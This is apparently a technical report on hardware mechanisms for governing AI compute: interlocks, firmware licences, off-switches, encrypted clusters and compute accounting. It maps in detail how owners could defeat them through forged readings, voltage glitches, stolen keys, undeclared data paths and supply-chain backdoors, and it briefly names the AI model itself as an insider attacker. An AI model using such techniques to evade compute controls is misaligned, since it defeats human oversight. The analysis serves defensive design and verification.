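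In the original, more ambitious concept by David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, devices would enforce agreed rules automatically and never report anything to an authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple, 2025) concluded that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations. Inspections are particularly useful for checking links because an inspector can see a cable that the accelerator cannot detect.

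### Where to put the guarantee processor

The guarantee processor could go in several places, including a chiplet (a small separate die in the accelerator's package) and the plug-in module that carries the BMC on some servers.

| Location | What it can observe | What it can block | How an owner might deceive or avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Instructions, memory and every link | The arithmetic or any link | Exploit a flaw in the chip's other firmware |
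| Chiplet | Traffic that the designer routes through it | That traffic | Use a route off the package that misses it |
| HBM | Weights and intermediate results | Access to data in that memory | Keep work in the die's own memory, or disguise where data came from |
| Network card | Traffic between servers or racks, and possibly HBM | Traffic through that card | Add a second card, use links inside the rack, or falsify memory readings |
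| Management module | Power use and possibly HBM | The power supply | Falsify its readings, since the main data does not pass through it |

An interlock closer to the arithmetic circuits can observe more but has to work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 900 GB/s over NVLink (Nvidia's fast link between GPUs), and 128 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection to the host and network card.

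A separate processor is easier to audit than one built into the die, but also easier to leave out. The interim report suggests cryptographically pairing each accelerator with its own guarantee processor, so that the accelerator won't run without it. The die would then need its own check, which loses some of the advantage of leaving the accelerator unchanged.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising location for a third-party project. Current cards handle up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second and often include encryption circuits and programmable processors. Data-centre operators can also replace the cards, as Amazon does in its version of Nvidia's NVL72 rack.

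However, the 72 accelerators in that rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. An interlock on the card could therefore limit how many racks work together but not what happens inside one. That might be enough to enforce a rule about the largest training runs, because 72 accelerators performing 10¹⁵ operations per second each would need 44 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. Chips four times as fast would still need 11 years. The interlock would not be enough to keep a model secret or count every operation.

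The card could try to learn more by reading HBM directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify the readings as they pass through other components. Nvidia's confidential mode also blocks other companies' devices from reading HBM directly.

The guarantee processor could detect false results by repeating a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like this processor to have as much capacity as one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's total. If it rechecked 0.5% of operations at random, it would have about a 39% chance of catching an owner who falsified 100 of them and a 99% chance of catching one who falsified 1,000. These checks wouldn't reveal a correct calculation done for an undeclared purpose.

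### Forming an encrypted cluster

Accelerators in a cluster need to recognise one another and exchange keys before they start work. Public-key cryptography is too slow for the main flow of data, so Petrie and Aarne use it only to deliver symmetric keys, which both encrypt and decrypt. Their protocol has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which, with a unique identity for each device.
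2. Each guarantee processor reads this map and lists the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside governance service that approves the connections or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
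6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

The choice in step 3 determines how much a regulator learns. An outside service would see the layout of every cluster before work began, and could limit a connection's speed or duration. It could also stop a data centre by failing to reply. A local table avoids depending on an outside service, but someone has to compile it honestly. For international use, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them.

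Step 5 of the outline is missing a signature. Anyone can encrypt a message with a recipient's public key, so encryption alone does not show who sent the session key. An impostor could send its own key under an approved device's name. Each guarantee processor should therefore use its private key to sign its session key, the recipient's identity and a nonce.

### What one compromised node can read or forge

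Each device in this protocol uses one session key for everything it sends. AI work often involves sending the same data to many recipients, so using one key saves the sender from encrypting it separately for each. The drawback is that every recipient has the sender's key.

Suppose accelerator A sends data to B and C, while C sends data only to D. An attacker takes control of B and can also reach the cables.

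| What the attacker wants to do | One key per sender | One key per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Read what A sends to B | Yes | Yes |
| Read what A sends to C | Yes | No |
| Forge a message from A to C | Yes | No |
| Read what C sends to D | No | No |

In a cluster of 1,000 accelerators that all exchange data, using one key per sender requires 1,000 keys, and every node holds all of them. An attacker who compromises one node can therefore read the whole cluster's traffic and impersonate any member. Using one key per pair would require 499,500 keys, but a compromised node would expose only the 999 it uses.

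To counter forgery, Petrie and Aarne propose that each sender occasionally sign a fingerprint of its recent messages with its private key, which the other nodes do not have. Recipients could then detect a forgery, but only after using the false data. Signing does not keep the traffic secret. If the cluster holds a valuable model, dividing its nodes into smaller groups with separate keys would limit the damage.

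Switches can also need keys. Some Nvidia network equipment combines results from several accelerators as they pass through, which reduces traffic but requires unencrypted data. Petrie and Aarne propose making these switches flexHEG devices too, with their own guarantee processors. The perimeter then has to protect the switches, or the operator has to give up this feature.

### What encryption would cost

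Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost using AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and adds an authentication tag. They allow roughly 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for the tag. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second, so

share of computing capacity = (bytes per second × 75)/(1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic on an H100 | Speed | Share of computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
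| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.48% |

The report gives these shares as about 3%, 11% and 0.5%. Its formula for PCIe mistakenly uses 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11.4%, but the stated 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The figure of 50 operations is rounded down from 56 (14 rounds of four operations each). Using 56, plus another 28 for the tag, would raise the NVLink share to 3.8%. In practice, a dedicated circuit would probably do the work, so the overhead would be mainly chip area and electricity rather than lost computing time.

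The estimates also leave out delay, which matters because accelerators often wait for each other's results. AES-GCM helps limit delay because the hardware can do most of the encryption work before the data arrives, then combine the result with the data in one quick step. The authentication tag can follow separately. But the H100's existing encryption of PCIe traffic adds some delay, and only a test on real workloads would show how much an interlock would add.

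AES-GCM must never use the same nonce twice with one key. A single repeat could reveal secret information that helps an attacker forge messages. A device that loses track of which nonces it has used after a power failure should therefore generate a new session key.

If full encryption requires too many resources, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a random sample of the data. Every block would carry what looks like an authentication tag, but only some tags would be real, and an attacker would not know which. If the recipient checked 1% of blocks, an attacker who changed 100 would escape detection 37% of the time, and one who changed 1,000 would almost never escape. An attacker who needed to change only one block, such as a report of total usage, would escape 99% of the time. Petrie and Aarne would therefore always authenticate the most important messages. The method leaves the data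 readable, so it can't keep a model secret.

### Limiting the size of a cluster

The interim report describes a maximum cluster size, adapted from a RAND proposal for a "fixed set" of chips. By default, each chip would communicate with others only very slowly. To work faster, a group of chips would agree on a list of members and confirm that their combined speed was below a limit. They could then exchange data quickly with each other but still only slowly with anything outside the group.

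Encryption is part of the enforcement because a chip outside the group cannot use data it can't decrypt. Authentication alone would stop that chip from contributing results as a member, but the chip could still read the group's traffic.

Suppose each group is limited to 64 accelerators that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. One group would need about 50 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. An owner who wanted to finish in 100 days would have to combine about 180 groups, so the limit's effectiveness depends on keeping the connections between groups slow.

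The interim report proposes averaging outside traffic over several days, so that an owner can load a model quickly and then work with little outside contact. If the limit were 10 megabytes per second averaged over five days, a group could move 4.3 terabytes in that time, enough to load a trillion-parameter model that takes up one terabyte. Training text would also fit within the limit, since reading 60 terabytes over 100 days averages about 7 megabytes per second. Backups could be exempt if only the same group could decrypt them.

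At that speed, groups would need 28 hours for each exchange of a full terabyte of updates, which would make ordinary large-scale training impractical. But a training method that compressed the updates a hundredfold would cut the exchange to 17 minutes. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to governance based on computing power. A regulator would have to set the limit conservatively and lower it as methods improved, although chips running a permanent fallback rule might never accept the change.

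Owners could also train separate models and combine them afterwards. The interim report and the 2025 overview give the example of "mixture of experts" models, in which different parts of a network handle different inputs. They say the experts exchange little data, so a chip could not easily detect that it was training one part of a larger system. Many current models do not fit this description. Petrie and Aarne themselves write that DeepSeek V3 chooses experts for each word fragment at every layer, which requires frequent communication when the experts are on different chips.

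The loophole remains for models that are trained separately and exchange only short messages or final answers, because a bandwidth limit cannot detect cooperation that involves so little data. The 2025 overview predicts that smaller experts will perform worse, which would limit the benefit. It suggests that regulators review basic records of training runs and look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

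### Adding up computation across chips

Enforcing a rule about total computation requires counting the work of every chip that contributed to a result, without counting any of it twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true total is 3,000.

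Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data. When a message arrives with the sender's log attached, the interlock updates each entry *s* by the rule

*L*new(*s*) = max(*L*old(*s*), *L*received(*s*))

and finds the total by adding all the entries. In the example, A ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which correctly gives 3,000.

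Each entry needs 16 bytes for an identity and 12 for a count, so a log for a million accelerators takes up 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. It would slow short messages considerably, though, because sending it takes about 0.3 milliseconds at 100 GB/s. They suggest letting intermediate nodes summarise groups of counts. Sending only the changed entries would also reduce the overhead.

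An accelerator might do more work after sending its log but before it finishes sending the data, which would make the total too low. To prevent this, the log could include an advance allowance for extra operations, and the interlock would stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeded that allowance. The interlock would also hold back new incoming data until the transfer ended.

The method depends on an accurate local count and on clearing old data. Each session starts with a count of zero, so the accelerator must stay off long enough for its memory to lose the previous session's results. Otherwise, an owner could restart it and continue unfinished work that no longer appeared in the log.

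Outside data is harder to account for. An owner could finish one training run, save the result and load it into another run as "training data". Petrie and Aarne propose logging the size and fingerprint of all incoming data, then having an auditor confirm that a sample is what the owner claims. Small amounts could enter without an explanation, but the log would keep a running total.

A regulator could instead impose a delay on outside data. Suppose each run may use up to 10²⁶ operations, and other runs can't use its result for three months. To reach 10²⁷, an owner would need ten runs with nine delays between them, or 27 months plus the running time. Petrie and Aarne give at least 30 months, which counts a delay for all ten runs. Even a delay of a few seconds might make it impractical to combine simultaneous runs, because they have to exchange results constantly.

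### Claims about which machines took part

A data-centre operator may want to show that all the accelerators it bought are connected in one place and that none have been diverted. Under the cluster protocol, each device could sign a record of the group it joined. The verifier would check the identities of the signing devices against the sales register, and could use a location ping to confirm where the group was. The operator would have to explain any missing device, which might be broken or idle rather than smuggled.

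Showing that no other machine helped is much harder. The 2025 overview describes "compute accounting", in which an owner accounts for all the capacity of its accelerators over a period. For example, 1,000 accelerators at 10¹⁵ operations per second could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If signed records covered 2 × 10²⁴ of those operations and confirmed that the chips were otherwise idle, the owner could show that it had not used them for a hidden training run. The proof covers only accelerators registered with the regulator, so smuggled chips could still have done the work.

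### Which links current systems protect

Nvidia's confidential mode covers the link between the accelerator and the host. Nvidia presents encrypted links between GPUs as new in Blackwell, which implies that Hopper does not encrypt its NVLink traffic. Many network cards can encrypt data that leaves the server, even if the accelerators do not encrypt their own links.

| Link | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
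| Accelerator to host | Encrypted in confidential mode | Encrypted in confidential mode |
| Accelerator to accelerator over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encryption available, according to Nvidia |
| Server to server | Depends on the network card and its settings | Depends on the network card and its settings |

It is less clear whether AMD's links are encrypted. The security features AMD advertises can help two devices recognise each other but do not by themselves encrypt the traffic between them. A designer should treat AMD's links as exposed unless the documentation for a particular model shows otherwise.

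Encrypting links doesn't by itself limit a cluster's size, since an owner could encrypt every link in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators without breaking any rule in the hardware. To limit the cluster, the guarantee processor would have to control the keys and withhold them from unapproved devices. Blackwell's encryption circuits might make this cheaper to add, but Nvidia's firmware would have to let the guarantee processor control the keys.

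### Closing the undeclared paths

A link outside the perimeter needs authentication whenever a guarantee depends on who sent the data. It also needs encryption if the data is secret or a rule restricts which chips may use it. A link inside a sealed enclosure needs neither, provided the enclosure keeps the attacker away from the wires and every device inside is trustworthy.

A designer could enclose a whole NVL72 rack instead of encrypting its NVLink traffic, but repairs would then be a problem. At the rate of hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, a rack of 72 accelerators could have up to about 11 interruptions a year, although not all would require opening it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, which they expect to work better in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed device disrupts the routes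 around it.

An enclosure or encryption doesn't help if data can leave by a path the designer forgot. Each tray in an NVL72 rack has several paths by which data could leave.

| Path out of the tray | Would an interlock on the rack-to-rack network card control it? |
|---|---|
| NVLink to the rack's switches | No |
| Network that joins the racks | Yes |
| Separate network for storage and the internet | No, unless its cards also have interlocks |
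| Management network | No |
| Slots for storage drives | No |

Even a slow exit can matter, because a management network commonly runs at one gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, more than 12 times the outside limit in the earlier example. An owner could also plug an ordinary network card into a spare slot, or use the host to pass data between two groups that the interlocks treat as separate.

For a cluster limit,

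limit broken = *G* or *K* or *P*

where *G* is a flaw that all the guarantee processors share, *K* is control of the keys that identify approved devices, and *P* is an undeclared path fast enough to join two groups. Stronger encryption on the declared links does not affect *P*.

The safest default is for every port to stay closed until the guarantee processor opens it. Ordinary outside data cannot come from an approved accelerator, so the ports that carry it would need a combined speed limit. Both rules are easiest to enforce on the die, where every route to the arithmetic circuits begins. If the interlock were on a network card, the designer would have to put the rest of the tray inside the enclosure and seal or remove its other connectors. At a known site, inspectors could also compare the cables with the declared map, but they would need to check the host's software connections too, because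 two groups can share data through a cable that both are allowed to use.

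## Combining the findings into a list of what must be enclosed

A perimeter is sufficient only if it encloses at least one component from every minimal cut set. A minimal cut set is a group of components that lets an attacker break a guarantee by controlling all of them, but not by controlling only some. Finding these sets for a complete design starts with two guarantees. The limit guarantee is that the accelerator stops when its allowance runs out, and the report guarantee is that every usage total the regulator accepts is accurate.

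The owner controls the host, the BMC, the network and the contents of the firmware flash from the start, so the sets omit them. For example, a set containing the flash and the firmware-signing key becomes the key alone. In the tables below, the "Basis" column names the source that identifies the weakness, and "inference" marks an entry that follows from how the design works.

### A reporting agent on the host

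The simplest design is a program on the host that reports what the accelerators are doing and passes on firmware measurements that the GPU signs.

| Minimal cut set | Promise broken | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | Limit | Petrie and Aarne |
| None beyond the host | Unsigned usage report | Inference |
| GPU's attestation key | Signed firmware report | Inference |
| GPU's root of trust | Signed firmware report | Inference |
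| Device-certificate key and the regulator's device register | Signed firmware report | Inference |

The first set is empty because the agent can't stop the accelerator, and the second is effectively empty because the owner already controls the host. Enclosing the GPU would change neither result. Enclosing the whole server would make the usage reports more reliable, but it would not cover servers without the agent.

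### The firmware licence in full

Petrie lists eight kinds of attack on his firmware licence, from altered firmware to stockpiled licences. Stockpiling doesn't belong in the map, because an owner who uses genuine licences later than expected has not exceeded the allowance. The other seven each involve one or more components. The version of the licence considered here keeps the used-licence record in fuses and the meter in memory on the die.

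| Minimal cut set for lifting the limit | What the owner gains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Firmware with no licence check | Petrie |
| Stored minimum version | Signed firmware from before licensing | Petrie |
| Used-licence record | Repeated use of one licence | Petrie |
| Device identity | One licence for thousands of chips | Petrie |
| Meter, or the wires that feed it | An allowance that never runs out | Petrie |
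| Halting circuit, or the path to it | Full speed after the allowance ends | Petrie |
| Supply voltage or clock | A check that wrongly succeeds | Petrie and Aarne |
| Open test port | Direct changes to the chip's internal state | Inference |
| Flaw in approved firmware | Work that avoids the check | Petrie |
| Firmware-signing key | Approved firmware with no licence check | Petrie |
| Licence-signing key | Unlimited licences | Petrie |

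The voltage entry shows how to reduce a set of components to its minimum. Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage disturbance that gets altered firmware past secure boot, which suggests that an attacker must control both the flash and the supply voltage. But the owner already has the flash, and a similar disturbance might defeat the licence check directly, so controlling the voltage is enough.

For the report promise, suppose the chip signs a statement of its meter reading and, as Petrie recommends, its firmware version, stored minimum version and used licences.

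| Minimal cut set for forging the report | Why the verifier accepts it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | The signature is genuine | Scher and Thiergart, for location reports |
| Root of trust | It can supply false firmware measurements | Inference |
| Meter, or the wires that feed it | The chip signs a false count | Petrie |
| Used-licence record | The chip signs a false record | Inference |
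| Supply voltage or clock | A disturbance can corrupt what the chip signs | Inference |
| Open test port | The owner can change values before the chip signs them | Inference |
| Flaw in approved firmware | Approved code requests the false signature | Inference |
| Firmware-signing key and reference-list key | Altered firmware is on the approved list | Inference |
| Device-certificate key and device register | An invented device looks genuine | Inference |
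| Verifier's copy of the manufacturer's root key | The verifier trusts the attacker's certificates | Inference |

The second table omits the licence-signing key because a chip's reports can reveal that the key was stolen. A thief can use the key to keep a chip running, but the chip will accurately report licence numbers that the regulator never issued.

The two tables give three lists:

- The physical perimeter must hold the root of trust, the fuses for the minimum version, device identity and used licences, the meter, the halting circuit and the attestation key. It must also hold the code that may request signatures, the voltage and clock detectors, and any test ports. All of these can be on the die.
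- The firmware flash, licence files, host, driver, BMC and network can stay outside. Signatures and version checks protect the firmware, while signatures, device identities and used-licence numbers protect the licences. Signatures and nonces protect the reports.
- No enclosure at the site can protect the four signing keys held elsewhere, the regulator's register and verifier, or a chip whose approved firmware has a flaw.

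A perfect enclosure would address the first eight rows of the limit table, but it would need working detectors because power has to cross any boundary. It would not address the last three rows, each of which is a complete attack by itself. If the used-licence record were stored in external memory, with no counter on the die to expose old copies, that memory would have to be added to the first list.

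The item in the last row of the limit table also determines who is in charge. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents with signed licences, argues that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governance authority. It treats custody of the key as a basic trust assumption, whether the holder is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders. In its design, the accelerator enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed. This limits the harm from one mistaken licence, but someone who stole the key could sign another. A lifetime maximum would eventually stop the thief, but it would stop honest owners at the same point.

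### The embedded off-switch

The off-switch has thousands of blocks that each control part of the chip, so its cut set for direct physical attack is much larger, but its other cut sets are still small.

| Minimal cut set for lifting the limit | Basis |
|---|---|
| Enough security blocks to make the chip useful | *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* |
| Computing route that no block controls | *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* |
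| Flaw or back door common to the blocks | *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* |
| Licence-signing key, or enough shares of it | *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* |
| Shared supply voltage, if the detectors and random timing fail | Inference |
| Random-number sources, if the owner has kept old licences | Inference |
| Test port that can change the blocks' allowances | Inference |

The main design does not sign usage reports, so it provides no guarantee about reported use. The issuer can still calculate the maximum total use from the licences it has signed, but it cannot tell which chips used them.

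The paper suggests putting some blocks in less accessible places, such as the logic layer of an HBM stack. That would make the first set harder to control, but would also bring the HBM into the perimeter. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block tight once engineers add glitch detectors and protections against leaking secrets. The concern about leaks is weaker for the main design, whose blocks contain no secret, but applies fully to the alternative blocks that store a shared key.

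### The interlock with a guarantee processor

For the interlock, suppose a tamper-responsive enclosure contains the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor, and that all declared traffic passes through the interlock. The rule limits total computation.

| Minimal cut set | Promise broken | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor, through a firmware flaw or a badly specified rule | Both | Petrie and Aarne |
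| Tamper sensors and guarantee processor | Both | Petrie and Aarne |
| Tamper sensors and the path from the guarantee processor to the accelerator | Limit | Inference |
| Undeclared path out of the enclosure | Both | Inference |
| Accelerator's readings, if the guarantee processor doesn't check them | Both | Petrie and Aarne |
| Enough rule-update keys | Limit | Petrie and Aarne |
| Accelerator diverted before pairing, if it can run alone | Limit | Petrie and Aarne |
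| Guarantee processor's attestation key | Report | Inference |
| Device-certificate key and device register | Report | Inference |

The tamper sensors force an attacker to control two components in two of the physical attacks, but they don't stop the attack in the first row, which arrives as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs, although this would not help if they all ran the same badly specified rule. They warn that one compromised processor could also sabotage legitimate work.

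The same derivation gives three lists for the host agent, the off-switch and the interlock.

| Design | Enclose physically | Leave outside, with cryptographic protection | Beyond any enclosure at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host agent | The GPU's root of trust and attestation key for firmware reports, and the whole server for usage reports | GPU-signed measurements in transit | Manufacturer's keys, device register, servers without the agent |
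| Embedded off-switch | The die, including the blocks, gates, random-number sources and test circuits | Host, network, processor that collects nonces, licence files | Licence-signing key, common design flaws, factory back doors, routes left without gates |
| Interlock | Accelerator, HBM, guarantee processor, interlock, the wires between them, sensors, battery and disabling mechanism | Declared links, switches that only forward data, rule updates | Rule-update and certificate keys, firmware flaws, accelerators without the interlock |

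Even a perfect interlock covers only the machines that have one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that devices in selected data centres can't provide evidence about activity in other data centres. But it suggests a strong use for the devices at military sites, where a short statement of compliance might be the only data that leaves an isolated system.

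### How the list changes with the promise and the attacker

If the firmware licence reports use instead of stopping it, the halting circuit no longer needs a physical enclosure, but the attestation key does. The meter and used-licence record still need one, because a chip with an uncompromised signing key can still sign a false count.

A regulator that both limits use and receives reports has an advantage over a covert owner, who must break both promises to stay hidden. Controlling the halting circuit keeps the chip running, but the signed report reveals it. The owner then needs the attestation key as well, or some other set from the report table. Six components appear alone in both tables, so controlling any one of them may be enough:

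- the root of trust
- the meter or its wires
- the used-licence record
- the supply voltage or clock
- an open test port
- a flaw in approved firmware

These should come first when the defender's budget is limited.

A tamper-evident seal helps only with sets of components that an attacker must open the machine to control, so it does not protect against the firmware flaw. The next table shows what protection each component needs.

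| Component | Limit against a covert owner | Limit against an overt owner | Report against a covert owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting circuit and the path to it | Seal and inspections | Tamper resistance or response | None |
| Meter and used-licence record | Seal and inspections | Tamper resistance or response | Seal and inspections |
| Supply voltage and clock | Detectors on the die and a seal | Detectors on the die | Detectors on the die and a seal |
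| Attestation key | None | None, unless renewal depends on reports | Erasure on intrusion |
| Flaw in approved firmware | Testing and forced updates | Testing before sale | Testing and forced updates |

An owner who bypasses the controls openly has no need to forge reports, but the regulator can't rely on seals. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable a chip when its enclosure detects intrusion. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage into the chip and might suit a retrofit. Antifuses, which are one-way switches, could permanently disrupt circuits across the die, but engineers would have to design them into the chip. A reactive material could burn the chip, but this option is more experimental.

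Erasing a PUF key protects less against a state if the key only decrypts the accelerator's firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak the firmware, which the state could then use on all its chips.

A state acting openly might also seize signing keys within its borders. If it can seize two of five key shares, it can issue licences alone when two signatures are required, but it needs another share from outside when three are required. The number of required signatures should exceed the number of shares that any one government can seize.

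The attacker might also be the AI model running on the accelerator. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for focusing on people who should not have the chip and neglecting this insider threat. A model without a human accomplice could not open an enclosure, so firmware flaws and remote access to voltage settings would matter most.

### Errors that spoil the map

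A cut-set map is only as good as its list of components and connections. Six common errors can make an exposed design look safe.

| Error | Why the design looks safe | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten test port or power input | The map lists parts but omits their connections | A pin or connector on the drawings has no entry in the map |
| State kept off the die | The firmware and licences have valid signatures | The chip accepts an old record of its licence use |
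| Component swapped before sealing | The seal is intact | The part's identity or internal structure differs from the approved record |
| Repair route | The enclosure is closed during normal use | Openings and replacement parts don't match the repair log |
| Verifier accepts stale evidence | Every signature is valid | The verifier accepts the same reply twice |
| Computing path without a gate | The main arithmetic circuits stop | The chip still produces useful results without a licence |

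A single entry for "power" can omit a supply that must be enclosed, because a large chip has several supply voltages. A detector on the main supply may not detect a disturbance on the one that feeds the root of trust. The reviewer should trace every input to the circuits that depend on it.

Repairs are easy to overlook because they are legitimate. If technicians open each of 1,000 enclosed racks four times a year, the site has about 11 openings a day. Petrie and Aarne call for maintenance procedures that prevent attackers from using repairs to disguise tampering. At minimum, two parties should attend each opening, and the rack should pass the same checks as a new one before they reseal it.

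Stale evidence is harder to recognise when the nonce is new. A verifier might check the nonce correctly but use a week-old list of revoked certificates, so a stolen key would keep working for up to a week after it was revoked. The verifier might also keep flawed firmware on its approved list. The map should therefore give a maximum age for each kind of evidence and include the verifier as a component.

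Petrie recommends tying usage checks to operations that the chip must perform often and are hard to disable. Small gaps may be acceptable. If an ungated route allows 10¹³ operations per second per chip, 10,000 chips would need about 32 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The same route might be fast enough to run a stolen model, though, so a reviewer has to judge the gap against what the mechanism is meant to prevent.

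### Tampering before the enclosure is sealed

An enclosure protects whatever is sealed inside it, so if someone has already replaced the guarantee processor, the enclosure will protect the replacement from inspection. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the most serious threat from states, because a back door added during design or manufacture can reach an entire production run. Opening and editing finished chips one at a time is much slower.

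| Stage | What an attacker might change | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a back door or leave a route without a gate | Independent review of the layout |
| Chip manufacture | Alter the circuits or make unrecorded chips | Images of sampled chips and a count of working dies |
| Key installation | Copy a device secret or certify an invented device | Comparison of certificates with production records |
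| Assembly | Swap a part or omit the guarantee processor | Sampled inspections and a chip that refuses to run without its paired processor |
| Transport and sealing | Substitute a complete board | Attestation before and after sealing, with both parties present |

Counting devices at each stage can reveal whether any are missing. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 working dies, certifies 9,900 devices and seals 9,850 accelerators. The manufacturer must account for 100 uncertified dies and 50 certified devices that were never sealed. Some will be ordinary rejects, so inspectors should see the rejected parts or proof that they were destroyed.

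Retrofits are especially exposed to earlier tampering because the owner may have had the accelerators for years before the enclosure arrives. Attestation can confirm a chip's identity and firmware, but it may miss a changed wire on the board. Comparing each board with a reference image would help, although detecting changes inside a chip package would require more expensive methods.

For monitoring devices that rival states would both have to trust, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests vetting by both sides and supply chains that the verifier trusts. One practical arrangement would be to deliver more devices than the site needs and let each side choose some at random to dismantle, so that the supplier would not know in advance which ones would go into use.

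As another safeguard, Petrie and Aarne suggest building some or all of the guarantee processor from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure may make physical alterations easier to see. The defender can also choose between different configurations that do the same work, which makes it harder for a factory to plant a back door that targets a particular circuit. The perimeter must then protect the configuration too.

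### Acceptance checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should first ask for evidence behind every trust assumption in the map. A statement that a component is secure isn't enough.

| Trust assumption | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reset the fuses | Results from specialists who tried on opened chips |
| Too few key holders cannot issue a licence | A test in which the chip rejects an incomplete set of signatures |
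| The enclosure responds before an attacker reaches the keys | Measured response times, including with external power disconnected |
| The chip stops without a licence | Tests of every type of arithmetic and every data route |
| The verifier rejects old evidence | Failed attempts to reuse replies and revoked certificates |

People who did not design the system should run the tests, with access to the drawings and source code. They should report the cost and success rate of each attack across many devices, since a single pass or fail is weak evidence of what unlocking a fleet would cost. They should also try to misuse the mechanism against a legitimate owner. *Embedded Off-Switches* makes preventing such misuse a security goal, requiring that its blocks not let anyone stop approved work, leak data or alter calculations.

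FIPS 140 certification, which tests physical defences, provides a partial model. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with its highest rating in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of those products, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Passing such a test would be good evidence that an enclosure or guarantee processor resists physical attack, but it would not show that every computing route has a gate or that the regulator's register is correct.

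Public contests can find weaknesses that a certificate misses. Petrie and Aarne cite one for Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, in which entrants with physical access recovered a secret from the chip's protected memory. Raspberry Pi announced the results in January 2025 and later revised the chip. An accelerator is far more expensive to attack this way, so a manufacturer might have to supply entrants with smaller test chips that contain the same security circuits.

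Testing of complete accelerators is still mostly at the planning stage. Petrie and Aarne budget two to ten person-years to adapt tamper-evident methods to data centres, and ten to 40 to design a guarantee processor. Both projects would ideally include attacks by outside testers. Ansari describes an audit framework by Brundage and colleagues that comes closer to a full acceptance programme. Its highest level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive tests of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring, but Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet feasible. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, from July 2026, notes that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals, without designs that engineers could build.

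The number of finished chips that inspectors must open and image depends on how common an alteration is. If a fraction *f* of a very large batch contains an alteration, the number of randomly chosen chips needed for a 95% chance of including at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *f*)

| Share of chips altered | Chips to examine | Cost of the chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
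| 1% | 299 | $9.0 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $89.9 million |

The cost includes the loss of every examined chip but not the laboratory work. The calculation also assumes that examiners recognise every alteration they see. As with seals, sampling works much better against widespread tampering than against a few altered chips. If the alteration is in the manufacturing mask, every chip made with that mask has it, so examining one chip well may be enough to find it.

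A map applies only to the hardware and firmware versions that the reviewer examined. A new board may add a connector, and a firmware update may add a command that can reach the meter. The manufacturer should compare every revision with the previous map and ask the reviewer for a new map before the regulator adds that version to its approved list. If an urgent security fix can't wait for a full review, the reviewer could examine the changed code first, approve the update for a fixed period, and complete the new map before the approval expires.
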